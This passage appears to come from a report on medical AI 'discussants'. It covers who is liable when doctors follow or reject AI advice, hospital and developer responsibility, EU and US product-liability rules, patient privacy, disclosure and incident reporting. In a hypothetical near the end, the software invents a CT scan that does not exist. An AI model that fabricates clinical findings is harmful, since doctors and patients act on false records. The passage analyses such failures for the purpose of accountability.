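A doctor can be blamed for following an AI system's advice or for ignoring it. Suppose a doctor had followed CaBot's plan in the Löfgren case and the lymph node biopsy had caused a serious bleed. The patient's lawyer could point out that most experts consider the biopsy unnecessary. If the doctor had skipped the biopsy and the disease had turned out to be lymphoma, the lawyer could cite CaBot's recommendation as a warning the doctor ignored. In both cases, the court would already know the outcome, which makes the rejected option look better than it did at the time.

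Software that stores its advice makes this worse because it keeps a record of every suggestion a doctor rejects. If the Kenyan officers who overrode red alerts had good reasons but didn't write them down, they would find it hard to prove those reasons in a lawsuit. A doctor who disagrees with a discussant should record why in a sentence or two. But if recording a disagreement takes longer than clicking "accept", doctors may start to accept advice they doubt.

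A doctor could eventually face criticism for not consulting an AI system. If most competent doctors used one for puzzling cases, a court might treat that as the standard of care. Evidence from clinical trials is still too limited to support that standard.

Hospitals are often liable for the negligence of the doctors they employ. They can also be at fault themselves, for example if they choose a tool that nobody has validated for their patients, fail to train their staff, or ignore a drop in accuracy. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, though in her experience this doesn't always happen. She also said hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

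Developers may be liable for a defective design, inadequate warnings or exaggerated claims. If a patient sues, they can argue that a doctor was supposed to check the advice. The US exemption from device regulation strengthens this defence, because software qualifies only if its purpose includes letting doctors judge the advice for themselves.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals object to bearing this responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want the FDA to make developers responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because they believe developers are best placed to evaluate them. Their argument is convincing for faults that a doctor can't see, such as an unannounced change of base model, but less so when the doctor could easily have caught the error by checking the patient's record.

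In the EU, suing a developer is about to become easier. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard for the patient to prove. US courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, so patients there may have to prove the developer was negligent.

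A fair way to divide responsibility would be to ask who could most easily have prevented the harm. If the software invented a CT scan and the developer had not included a check of the findings against the record, the developer would be mainly at fault. If the hospital had switched that check off to save time, it would be more at fault. If the software had clearly warned that no scan was on file and the doctor operated anyway, the doctor would be mostly to blame. Contracts between hospitals and suppliers can shift the cost between them, so a hospital should settle these cases in writing before it uses a discussant.

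### Privacy, disclosure and incident reports

A doctor who enters a patient's case into a public AI discussant may break privacy law even if the diagnosis is right. In the US, a hospital generally needs a contract with any outside company that handles identifiable patient records on its behalf, and logging in with a personal Google account doesn't create one. EU and UK law give health data special protection and require an assessment before any processing that poses a high risk to patients. Deleting the patient's name may not be enough, because a rare disease combined with an age, a town and an admission date can identify someone.

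Since September 2025, Texas has required doctors to disclose their use of AI in diagnosis to patients, but the US has no general national rule. Even where the law doesn't require it, a doctor should tell the patient when an AI discussant's suggestion is the main reason for an invasive test, since the patient may reasonably want another opinion before agreeing to it.

If a discussant is a medical device, serious harm triggers reporting duties. US hospitals have ten working days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, and manufacturers normally have 30 calendar days. The EU and the UK have their own reporting systems. Software that qualifies for the US exemption is not a device, so these duties don't apply to it. A doctor who noticed in time that the software had invented a scan might close the window without reporting it, and other hospitals could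 not learn about the error. Hospitals that use exempt software should therefore keep their own record of such errors, including those that harmed nobody, and require the supplier to share reports from other customers.
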